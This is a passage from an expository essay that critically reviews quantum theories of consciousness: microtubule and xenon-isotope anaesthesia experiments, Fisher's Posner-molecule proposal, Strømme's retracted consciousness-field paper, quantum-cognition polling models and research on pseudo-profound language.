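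The blinding is good, but every session with the drug came after every session without it. Tolerance could therefore explain the delay, since animals can become less sensitive to an anaesthetic they receive repeatedly. Khan and colleagues estimated, on their most cautious assumption, that tolerance would account for 40 of the 69 seconds, which they considered too little to explain the result.

Their other figures make tolerance more plausible. Four rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions, although this took about 70 days. When Khan and colleagues removed eight outlying measurements from the drug sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the delay shrank from 37–109 seconds to 13–43. The middle of the new interval, 28 seconds, is less than they had allowed for tolerance. A second group of rats given only dummy injections on the same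 schedule would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

Studies elsewhere provide some support. *Conscious active inference II*, from the same laboratory, calls a recent mouse study a dramatic confirmation. Ma and Wang say more cautiously that the study broadly replicated the effect with other drugs that act on microtubules. In an earlier study of breast-cancer surgery, patients who had received microtubule-stabilizing chemotherapy needed more opioid painkillers than other patients, but not more anaesthetic.

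If the effect is real, it would show that microtubules influence how quickly an animal stops responding, but none of these animal experiments measured a quantum state. Microtubules carry supplies to the synapses, so a drug that alters them could affect anaesthesia through ordinary chemistry. Khan and colleagues accept that their result may be consistent with classical theories of consciousness. A stronger test would measure a specific quantum signal in a living brain and change it without altering the microtubules' ordinary functions.

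### Fisher's phosphorus

In a 2015 proposal, Matthew Fisher, a physicist in California, looked for the quantum state in biology that was least vulnerable to decoherence, rather than arguing that a fragile one survives in the brain. He settled on the spins of atomic nuclei, which interact very weakly with their surroundings, and in particular on phosphorus, whose nucleus has the same two-valued spin as the electron described in the first section.

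1. An enzyme splits a molecule that contains two phosphorus atoms, leaving their nuclear spins entangled.
2. The resulting phosphates join calcium to form clusters called Posner molecules, each with nine calcium atoms and six phosphates. The clusters protect the spins for seconds, minutes or longer.
3. Entangled clusters drift into different neurons.
4. The spins affect whether clusters bind together and break up, which releases calcium. Calcium triggers the release of transmitter, so the two neurons tend to fire together.

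Each stage is a testable claim about chemistry. The second is in doubt. Ma and Wang cite calculations in which real clusters are less symmetrical than Fisher assumed and lose their entanglement much sooner. Nobody has yet observed entangled spins in an identified Posner molecule.

In one experiment, lowering calcium in the brains of mice deepened anaesthesia, and adding calcium reversed this. Calcium-43, whose nucleus has a spin, worked no differently from calcium-40, which has none. This counts against the idea that nuclear spins matter here, though not decisively, since Fisher's proposal is mainly about phosphorus. Lithium's two isotopes affect the behaviour of rats differently, which is more favourable to the idea, but there are chemical explanations that involve no Posner molecules.

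The no-signalling theorem also limits Fisher's mechanism. Entangled clusters could make two neurons fire together more often, but nothing that happens to one cluster could change how often the other neuron fires. Neurons already coordinate their firing through ordinary connections, so it is unclear what entanglement would add. Even if it did add something, the proposal is about neural function and doesn't explain why the result is conscious.

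Another claim about nuclear spins comes from brain scans. Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported magnetic-resonance signals that followed the heartbeat in people who were awake, and interpreted them as signs of entanglement in the brain. A critic replied that the pulsing of blood and tissue could produce such signals. Ma and Wang found no independent replication.

### Xenon and the Google–Koch proposal

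The most intriguing result about nuclear spin involves xenon, a gas that is almost inert but works as an anaesthetic. In 2018, Li and colleagues gave mice four isotopes of it. The isotopes have practically the same chemistry and differ in mass by only a few per cent, but only two have a nuclear spin. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* lists the concentrations needed to stop the mice from righting themselves.

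| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed | Relative potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70 ± 4% | 1 |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72 ± 5% | 0.97 |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99 ± 5% | 0.71 |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105 ± 7% | 0.67 |

(A concentration of 105% makes sense only as a pressure relative to that of normal air.) The isotopes with spin are about 30% weaker, a difference several times the stated errors. If the result holds up, a quantum property of a nucleus affects whether a mouse responds, which is more than any of the microtubule experiments has shown.

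Xenon's spin could affect consciousness without consciousness being a quantum state. *Magnetic field effects in biology* describes a more modest explanation. Some chemical reactions pass through a stage with two unpaired electrons, called a radical pair, and the joint spin of these electrons affects what the reaction produces. A nearby nucleus with spin acts as a tiny magnet and changes the proportions of the products. Many biologists think birds sense the Earth's magnetic field through reactions of this kind. Xenon's spin could alter the chemistry of a receptor in this way, and the receptor could then affect consciousness as any other drug target does.

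Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, and collaborators at Google Quantum AI and several universities have built a research programme on the result, set out in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*. The Allen Institute's *Quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness* explains that they reverse Penrose's idea, proposing that experience arises when a superposition forms, not when it collapses, and is richer when the superposition contains more states. Koch remains sceptical and has written that the brain is "wet and warm", hardly a good place for subtle quantum effects.

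The conjecture is incomplete as stated. Any state is a superposition in terms of some other set of states, so one must choose a set before one can say when a superposition forms. Decoherence might single out a suitable set, but it also limits how long superpositions of those states last.

Koch's group expects xenon with a larger spin to create larger superpositions, which would enrich experience and so counteract the anaesthetic effect. Xenon-131 should then be the weakest anaesthetic of the four isotopes. In the mice it was slightly stronger than xenon-129, but the difference was within experimental error. The data therefore support a difference between isotopes with and without spin, but do not yet support the idea that more spin means more experience.

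The group is now trying to repeat the xenon result in flies and in lab-grown human brain cells. A positive result in the cells would support a link between nuclear spin and neural function, but not a link to consciousness, because the cells cannot report whether they are conscious.

The boldest experiment on the list would couple a human brain to a quantum computer to entangle the two and expand the person's consciousness. Koch calls this "total science fiction right now". Even if someone managed to do it, the result would be hard to interpret. After the coupling ended, the person's reports could not reveal the entanglement, just as tests on one particle of an entangled pair cannot. During the coupling, the computer could affect her as any electrical stimulation might, so a change in her experience need not come from entanglement.

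### Can a digital computer be conscious?

People often cite these theories to argue that digital computers cannot be conscious, however intelligently they behave. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts fourteen objections to digital consciousness by what each one claims, and two of them come from Penrose.

The Gödelian objection concerns what a computer can do. If conscious understanding includes an ability that no program can have, no digital computer can have such understanding. The objection shows that digital consciousness is strictly impossible only if the disputed argument from Gödel's theorem is sound and nothing can be conscious without that ability. A quantum computer would also lack the ability, because an ordinary computer can calculate anything that a quantum computer can, although it may take impractically long. Tracking 300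 entangled qubits exactly would generally require an ordinary computer to store more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Penrose therefore needs new physics that goes beyond both ordinary and quantum computation.

The other objection concerns what a computer is *made of*. It does not depend on Gödel, and it requires three things to be true.

1. Human consciousness depends on a quantum process over and above ordinary chemistry.
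2. Nothing could be conscious without that process.
3. Digital computers lack it, and calculating its effects is no substitute for having it.

The experiments described above address the first condition but have not established it. The second condition does not follow from the first. Human brains use sodium ions to carry signals, but few people conclude that a mind without sodium is impossible. Likewise, if neurons use Posner molecules or radical pairs, these might be only one of several ways to perform the same function.

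The third condition is less obvious than it looks, because if gravity collapses every superposition of masses, it does so in silicon as well as in tubulin. A supporter of Orch OR therefore has to explain what "orchestration" is and why a chip cannot have it. Koch conjectures that superpositions bring experience wherever they form, which seems to include the electrons in a transistor. He accepts that at least simple forms of consciousness would then be far more widespread than people assume.

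Philosophers have long asked whether simulating a process can replace having it. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. People who think consciousness is like the storm can reject digital consciousness without quantum theory. Discovering that brains use entanglement would not change the minds of those who think it is like addition.

If all three conditions were true, they would rule out conscious digital computers but not conscious machines in general, because engineers could in principle build the required process into a device. Campero and colleagues therefore say that the strength of the quantum objection depends partly on whether a quantum computer counts as digital.

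## How recent consciousness theories borrow the authority of quantum physics

Hameroff and Fisher each named a physical process and a place in the brain where it happens, so experiments can prove them wrong. A theory can also use the notation of quantum physics without naming either. A clear recent example is "Universal consciousness as foundational field" by Maria Strømme, a professor of materials science at Uppsala University in Sweden who normally works on nanotechnology. The journal *AIP Advances* published the paper in November 2025 and retracted it six months later.

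Uppsala University at first promoted the paper with an interview on its website, *Consciousness as the foundation*. In it, Strømme presented a theory in which consciousness comes first and time, space and matter arise afterwards. In this theory, telepathy and near-death experiences would be natural consequences of a shared field of consciousness, to which each person's consciousness returns at death. Within three weeks, the university's own physicists objected in *Statement* (Brenner and Zabzine, 2025), which distanced the Department of Physics and Astronomy from the article and criticized the university's handling of it.

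### A field called Φ

The main ideas of Strømme's theory come from outside physics. Lövgren (2026), in *Börja med människan, inte kosmos*, an evaluation in a Swedish philosophy journal, traces them to Sydney Banks, a Canadian New Age writer who taught that everything rests on universal mind, consciousness and thought. In the theory, according to Closer to Truth's *Strømme's Universal Consciousness as Foundational Field*, mind is the source, consciousness is the field, and thought gives the field a form.

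Strømme translated these ideas into the language of quantum theory. forumNordic's *Universal Consciousness as a Foundational Field* sets out the notation. The model has four stages.

1. Before the Big Bang there is only undifferentiated consciousness, in a state |Φ₀⟩. This is a superposition of all the forms that reality could take: |Φ₀⟩ = c₁|Φ₁⟩ + c₂|Φ₂⟩ + c₃|Φ₃⟩ + …
2. Universal thought turns the superposition into one of its terms, |Φₖ⟩, with probability |cₖ|².
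3. The field then changes according to a wave equation, and space, time and matter emerge from it.
4. Individual minds are localized excitations of the field, much as electrons are excitations of the electron field.

For the second stage Strømme offers several possible mechanisms, among them symmetry breaking. Physicists usually illustrate symmetry breaking with a field whose energy depends on its value like this:

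V(Φ) = (λ/4)(Φ² − v²)²

(Visser, in *Skeptical Scrutiny of a Bold Synthesis*, a commentary produced with the chatbot Grok, attributes a formula of this form to her paper.) Here λ and v are constants. The energy is λv⁴/4 when Φ is zero, and it falls to zero when Φ equals v or −v. A field that starts at zero is like a ball balanced on a hill between two valleys, and the slightest disturbance sends it down one side or the other. The standard wave equation for such a field is

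(1/c²) ∂²Φ/∂t² − ∇²Φ = −λΦ(Φ² − v²)

The left side describes how a wave travels, and the right side describes a force pushing the field towards the nearest valley. Both formulas are legitimate physics. They also describe a simplified version of the Higgs field, which gives electrons and other particles their mass.

### What the name contributes

A comparison with the Higgs field shows what is missing. Physicists knew its v from the strength of the weak nuclear force. When they found the Higgs particle in 2012, its mass gave them λ, about 0.13. They also had a rule for how the field acts on other things: the heavier a particle, the more strongly the field affects it. With these, they could calculate that a Higgs particle should turn into a pair of bottom quarks about 58% of the time, and test that prediction by experiment.

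Strømme's field has no such rule. forumNordic's sympathetic summary lists "interactions with physical fields" as a subject for future research, along with the quantization of Φ, the step that would make it a quantum field. Until someone specifies the interactions, Φ could follow its equation perfectly without any instrument or brain registering it. The calculation would also be the same if Φ had a name unrelated to consciousness.

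Every symbol in physics is a label, including the *q* for electric charge. Physicists can specify the force one charge exerts on another, and therefore what they would see if they were wrong. The name "consciousness" adds no such force to the wave equation, so the predictions of existing physics stay the same.

Another problem with the analogy between minds and particles is that excitations of one field are all of the same kind. Physicists therefore cannot tell one electron from another except by its state of motion and spin, whereas minds differ in their memories, languages and tastes. According to Closer to Truth's summary, living bodies provide the complex sites where universal consciousness becomes individual. That seems reasonable, but then brains explain the differences between minds, and Φ adds only the assertion that minds are conscious at all.

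### Thought as an operator

Strømme calls the state before the Big Bang formless because it is a superposition. But a superposition is a definite state, as the tilted magnet in the first section showed, so Strømme would need another reason to call it formless.

What universal thought does to this state is also unclear. In *Could consciousness be a fundamental field?*, a discussion on an internet forum, an anonymous participant who claims to be a theoretical physicist asks what sort of mathematical object it could be. It cannot be the Schrödinger equation, which never picks out one term. It looks more like a projection, the operation that keeps one term of a superposition and deletes the rest. But a projection P does nothing the second time, as the electron from the first section shows:

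P (0.8 |up⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩) = 0.8 |up⟩

P (0.8 |up⟩) = 0.8 |up⟩

The participant therefore objects that one of the paper's equations makes no sense, because it applies the operator repeatedly. The point about projections is correct. A different operator might keep differentiating the field, but Strømme would have to specify it. As it stands, "universal thought" is a new name for collapse and doesn't explain when collapse happens or which term survives.

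Another problem is that the proposed mechanism for producing time already uses time. The Debrief's *New Study Claims "Universal Consciousness" Existed Before the Big Bang* quotes Strømme's statement that the collapse "is not temporal (since time does not yet exist)". But a ball takes time to roll off a hill, and the wave equation above contains *t*.

Many physicists who work on quantum gravity also suspect that space and time emerge from something deeper, so they face a similar difficulty. But in their better-developed models they can calculate part of the result. In 2006, Shinsei Ryu and Tadashi Takayanagi found a formula that gives the area of a surface in a certain kind of curved space from the amount of entanglement in a quantum system that doesn't contain that space. There is no comparable formula for calculating a distance from a state of universal consciousness.

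### Predictions without sizes

To her credit, Strømme lists predictions. Under her theory, focused intention should produce anomalies in quantum fluctuations, and two people meditating should affect each other's brain activity. Wars and natural disasters should leave traces in random-number generators, as some controversial studies have reported. Early effects of consciousness might also have left an imprint in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation from the hot early universe.

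None of these predictions specifies the size of the effect, so it is hard to say what would count as failure. Anyone who looks for "non-random patterns" in a large enough picture will find some, so a prediction has to specify the pattern beforehand. In 2011 the scientists who had made the most detailed radiation map then available pointed out that it contains the letters "SH", Stephen Hawking's initials.

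The predictions also seem to come from the literature on parapsychology, because nothing in the wave equation mentions intention or disasters. By Lövgren's account, the works that Strømme cites for mental effects on physical systems include Harold Puthoff's 1989 article on the energy of empty space and Peter Milonni's *The Quantum Vacuum* (1994). Puthoff had earlier run the remote-viewing project at the Stanford Research Institute, but his article is about electromagnetism. Milonni's book is a standard textbook. Neither reports a measurement of what anyone's mind does to anything. (Lövgren is too quick in his turn when he reports that scientists generally regard the works she cites here as pseudoscience. That is not true of Milonni's.)

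Lövgren argues that if failed experiments would refute the theory, it is already in trouble, because he thinks no reputable journal has published the telepathic effects it predicts. If they would not refute it, he argues, scientists have little reason to take it seriously. The second argument is sound, but the first is overstated. *Strømmes teori om medvetandet är värd att ta på allvar* (Brusewitz, Videgård and Parker, 2026) cites Etzel Cardeña's favourable review of parapsychology in *American Psychologist*, a reputable journal. The main weakness of such effects is that sceptical laboratories cannot reliably reproduce them. Even a solid demonstration of telepathy would not favour Φ over any other explanation, since Φ implies nothing about how strong telepathy should be or how it should weaken with distance.

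### Is it at least good philosophy?

In a radio interview in December 2025, Strømme said it was important to her to publish in a scientific journal, and that publishing in a philosophical one would have been very easy. Lövgren answers that no reputable philosophical journal would have considered the paper.

Lövgren's most interesting objection is that Strømme's universal consciousness, in its original state as a formless field, has no definite character, and he doubts that anything remains of the concept of consciousness without one. Every experience he can think of has a definite character. Sichuan pepper, for example, tastes flowery and cool in one exact way, even if he can't describe it. A defender could reply that some experienced meditators report awareness without any content. But they report it as a recognizable state, different from dreamless sleep, so even that experience seems to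 have some character.

He also thinks Strømme misdescribes her opponents. She contrasts her view with a "scientific materialism" on which consciousness is a by-product of processes in the brain. But plenty of philosophers who reject materialism accept that human consciousness arises through the brain, including many who think every particle has a trace of experience. The recurrence of an idea in Hinduism, Sufism and Christian mysticism does not show that it is true. Some Buddhist schools that Strømme might count as allies deny that there is a self, or even consciousness.

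His last complaint is that the theory explains almost nothing. He lists twelve questions, such as which animals are conscious, when consciousness evolved, and whether people can perceive things unconsciously, and finds no informative answer to any of them. It is fair to expect answers from a paper that a physics journal published as a scientific model with testable predictions, though not from idealism as a philosophical position, which does not compete with neuroscience over such details.

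*AIP Advances* retracted the paper on 13 May 2026. Uppsala University's *(Unpublished article) Consciousness as the foundation* (2026) states that the university took down its interview six days later because of the retraction, but does not explain why the paper was retracted. The objections above do not depend on the retraction. Closer to Truth's page still cites the paper without mentioning the retraction.

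The argument continued in September. Brusewitz and colleagues defended Strømme in the magazine *Forskning & Framsteg*, partly by arguing that decades of expensive research have failed to explain how a brain produces consciousness. They count this failure as "negative" evidence that scientists are on the wrong track. Lövgren (2026), in *Nära döden-upplevelser ryms inom vanlig vetenskap*, replied that at least three testable theories of consciousness have emerged in the past twenty years, and that their supporters are now running joint experiments to decide between them.

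Lövgren is right about the progress, but it has mostly been on what consciousness does and which brain processes accompany it. Why any of those processes should feel like something remains as puzzling as ever. Strømme's theory does not solve that puzzle either, because Strømme states that a certain field is conscious, and one can still ask why that feels like something.

### Koch's idealism

Christof Koch, who works with Google on the idea that superpositions give rise to experience, was also arguing for idealism by 2026. He had spent decades as a conventional neuroscientist, looking for the brain activity that accompanies seeing a face or hearing a tone. In *Then I Am Myself the World* (2024), he describes a psychedelic experience in which his sense of self disappeared.

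His most developed published argument comes from integrated information theory, which an earlier section described. He set out the argument with Giulio Tononi and others in a 2022 article on free will.

1. My experience exists, and it exists for me, whether or not anyone else observes it.
2. A physical system exists for itself in this way only if it has causal powers over itself as a single whole, which is what the quantity Φ measures. (This Φ has nothing to do with Strømme's.)
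3. A stone or a table is not a whole of this kind. It exists only as a collection of parts, or as an object for someone who perceives it.
4. So the only things that exist in the full sense are conscious ones.

These steps do not use quantum physics. Calculating Φ requires a table of which states of a system follow which. The two-part system in the earlier section, whose parts swap a 0 and a 1, could just as well be made of cogs.

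Experiments on entangled particles have ruled out an older picture of matter, and an idealist can use this result from quantum physics to attack the view that everything is physical. But the experiments don't settle whether matter is mental, because de Broglie–Bohm theory and many worlds both fit the results and describe a completely physical world.

The argument from integrated information therefore depends on its second step, not on quantum theory, and that step is highly controversial. Many philosophers think a system could have causal power over itself and feel nothing. In 2023, more than a hundred consciousness researchers signed an open letter that called the whole theory pseudoscience. That seems too harsh, because the theory makes definite claims about particular circuits. Koch's separate quantum conjecture cannot support the argument, because a materialist could accept a positive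 result from his xenon experiments.

### Using the mathematics without the physics

Quantum cognition, a branch of psychology, borrows from quantum theory in a way that is entirely legitimate. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked about a thousand Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half heard the question about Clinton first and half the question about Gore. These are the shares who answered yes, leaving out people without an opinion on both:

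| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 53% | 59% |
| Gore | 76% | 67% |

People found Gore less honest after thinking about Clinton, and Clinton more honest after thinking about Gore. In ordinary probability theory, the probability of "yes to both" does not depend on which question comes first. A psychologist can still handle the effect by treating the two orders as different situations, but then the theory does not predict how the results of the two orders are related.

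Tests of an electron's spin have order effects built in. The electron from the first section gives "up" 64% of the time if the vertical test comes first, but only 50% of the time if it comes after a sideways test. One total stays the same, however. Count "up" and "right" as yes, and "down" and "left" as no. The chance that the two answers agree is

vertical first: 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.5

sideways first: 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.5

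This holds for any pair of yes-or-no tests of this kind. If A and B are the projections for the two yes answers, the chance of agreement is the average value of

1 − A − B + AB + BA

which does not change when A and B trade places. So the theory makes a prediction about opinion polls with no adjustable numbers in it: the share of people who say yes to both or no to both should not depend on the order. For Clinton and Gore it was about 78% either way.

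Zheng Wang, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues tested this rule on about seventy national surveys in 2014, and it held very well. It had failed in an earlier analysis of a poll about two disgraced baseball players, but the interviewers in that poll read out new information before each question, and the model does not account for how such information changes people's state of mind.

The approach has difficulties. A person who calls Clinton honest and then answers the question about Gore will nearly always repeat her first answer if asked about Clinton again. But an electron tested vertically and then sideways is equally likely to give either result when tested vertically again. Andrei Khrennikov, Busemeyer and others pointed out in 2014 that the simple spin-like models cannot produce both the order effect and the repeated answer, and theorists have since turned to more general kinds of measurement.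 David Kellen and colleagues showed in 2018 that models based on ordinary probability can also satisfy the rule about agreement. Quantum probability may be only a convenient way of summarizing how one question affects the answer to the next.

Psychologists can have this dispute without mentioning the brain's physics, because the models don't depend on it. In a widely discussed 2013 article, Emmanuel Pothos and Busemeyer explicitly used quantum theory for its rules of probability and set aside the idea of a quantum brain. Mathematics has moved between fields this way before. Astronomers developed the bell-shaped curve to deal with errors in their observations, and in the nineteenth century Adolphe Quetelet found that it also fitted the chest measurements of Scottish soldiers. The shared curve didn't mean that the soldiers and the stars had the same physics.

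Darren Edwards, a psychologist at Swansea University, goes further in his N-Frame model. In a 2025 paper, he uses quantum probability to model the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. For example, they may think a woman with a radical past is more likely to be a feminist bank clerk than a bank clerk. He applies the same mathematics to experiments on conscious intention and the double slit, and concludes that cognition and quantum systems are structurally and functionally equivalent. He then proposes that consciousness takes an active part in collapsing the wave function.

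The last proposal does not follow from the equivalence. A weight bouncing on a spring and a current in a simple radio circuit obey the same equation, with mass and stiffness in place of two electrical quantities. An engineer can study either to learn about the other, but the spring carries no current. Likewise, a model that fits people's judgements about bank clerks gives no information about what happens to an electron when someone observes it.

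Edwards also draws on QBism, which connects quantum states with a person's beliefs. For a QBist, collapse is a change in those beliefs. If Edwards means only this, consciousness takes part in collapse just as it takes part in changing one's mind about anything. But he seems to mean that consciousness makes the physical world definite, and QBism doesn't support that claim. The claim would then rest entirely on the double-slit experiments, which are weak evidence for the reasons given in an earlier section.

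### Why it persuades

Strømme told her university that Einstein, Schrödinger, Heisenberg and Planck had explored similar ideas, and that early quantum physicists had reached them "using scientific methods". These physicists used scientific methods to discover how atoms behave, but Einstein rejected such ideas, Heisenberg gave the decisive role to the measuring apparatus, and Schrödinger and Planck based their views on reasons older than quantum theory.

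A quotation from a great physicist is good evidence when it reports what he learned as a physicist, but Planck had no more evidence than anyone else on whether matter derives from mind. Readers who see only the quotation can't easily tell whether it reports physics or a personal opinion, and a collection that leaves out Einstein's remark will make the founders look unanimous. Ken Wilber, an American writer on spirituality, was sympathetic to the founders' mysticism and collected their mystical passages in *Quantum Questions* (1984), but even he warned against using them this way. He argued in his introduction that hardly any of the founders thought physics supported mysticism, and that they had turned to it because physics left so much out.

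Some of the borrowed authority also comes from shifts in the meaning of words, such as "energy." People say that everything is energy, that a thought is energy, and that a thought must therefore be able to affect anything. In physics, energy is a quantity measured in joules, and its total stays the same when things interact. A brain uses about 20 joules a second, most of which soon ends up as heat. That rate is nearly the same whether a person is wishing a friend well or adding up a bill, and it is not evidence that the wish affects the friend.

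The meaning of "field" shifts in a similar way. A person's field of awareness is whatever she is aware of, and this everyday metaphor makes a physical field of consciousness sound half familiar before anyone has defined it. The meaning of "observer" changes more. Wigner's question about a friend who reads a dial arises because people do read dials. Strømme replaces the observer with a universal thought that is "not personal intellectual thought", at a stage when there are no dials, friends or laboratories. Any force Wigner's argument had came from the friend, so it does not carry over to a universal thought.

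David Chalmers joked in the 1990s that quantum theories of consciousness may owe their appeal to a law of minimization of mystery: consciousness and quantum mechanics are both baffling, so perhaps they have a common source. Such guesses are sometimes right. Continental drift explains both why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and why the same fossil reptiles turn up on both sides of the Atlantic. But it does so because geologists can work out where to expect the fossils from the single hypothesis that the continents were once joined. Nobody has derived an experience such as the taste of coffee from the measurement problem, or used such an experience to derive the Born rule.

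### Sentences that mean nothing

In 2015 Gordon Pennycook, then a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and four colleagues published experiments on how easily people find depth in empty language. They used sentences that websites had assembled at random from fashionable words, and one of the websites took its words from Deepak Chopra's Twitter posts. Several sentences borrowed terms from physics, including "Imagination is inside exponential space time events" and one that promised "access to the quantum soup itself".

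In the first study, about 280 students rated ten such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and about a quarter of the students gave an average of 3 or more. Students who did better on reasoning tests tended to give lower ratings, while those with stronger religious or paranormal beliefs tended to give higher ones.

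A second study added real posts by Chopra. People found them slightly more profound than the random sentences, 2.77 against 2.46, but their ratings of the two sets were strongly correlated (0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This does not prove that the posts are meaningless, because people who like random sentences also tend to like ordinary motivational sayings, which do mean something. Part of the correlation reflects a general willingness to be impressed. To account for this, Pennycook and colleagues included such sayings in the last two studies and measured how well people distinguished them from nonsense.

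Craig Dalton objected in 2016 that readers may find real insight in a random sentence by giving it their own meaning, as people do with poems. That is surely true of some readers. Pennycook and colleagues replied that the sentence itself did not convey the meaning a reader adds. This also seems right, but if readers were adding meaning, their high ratings look less foolish.

Anthony Evans and colleagues (2020) later extended the result to science. They built nonsense out of physics terms and asked nearly 2,000 people in three studies how true it sounded. People who believed the spiritual nonsense tended to believe the scientific kind as well, but trust in science predicted belief in the scientific kind more strongly. Knowing some science helped people distinguish the two, since the more they knew, the less their response to one kind predicted their response to the other.

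Who makes a claim also affects how credible people find it. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed meaningless statements to 10,195 people in 24 countries and attributed them either to a scientist or to a spiritual guru. About 76% rated the scientist's statement at or above the middle of the credibility scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. Trusting scientists more is usually sensible, since few people can check a physics paper and scientists are more often right about physics, but that trust is misplaced when a scientist speaks outside their field.

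Equations can have the same effect. In 2012 the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research summaries. He had added a sentence with an irrelevant formula to some of them. People from the humanities and social sciences rated the summaries higher with the formula, but those trained in mathematics, science or technology did not. This was a single small study, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

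These experiments show that a feeling of depth, a professor's name and a line of symbols will raise many readers' confidence in a text whether or not it has any content. Strømme's paper is not a random string of words, and one can tell whether it is empty only by reading its equations.
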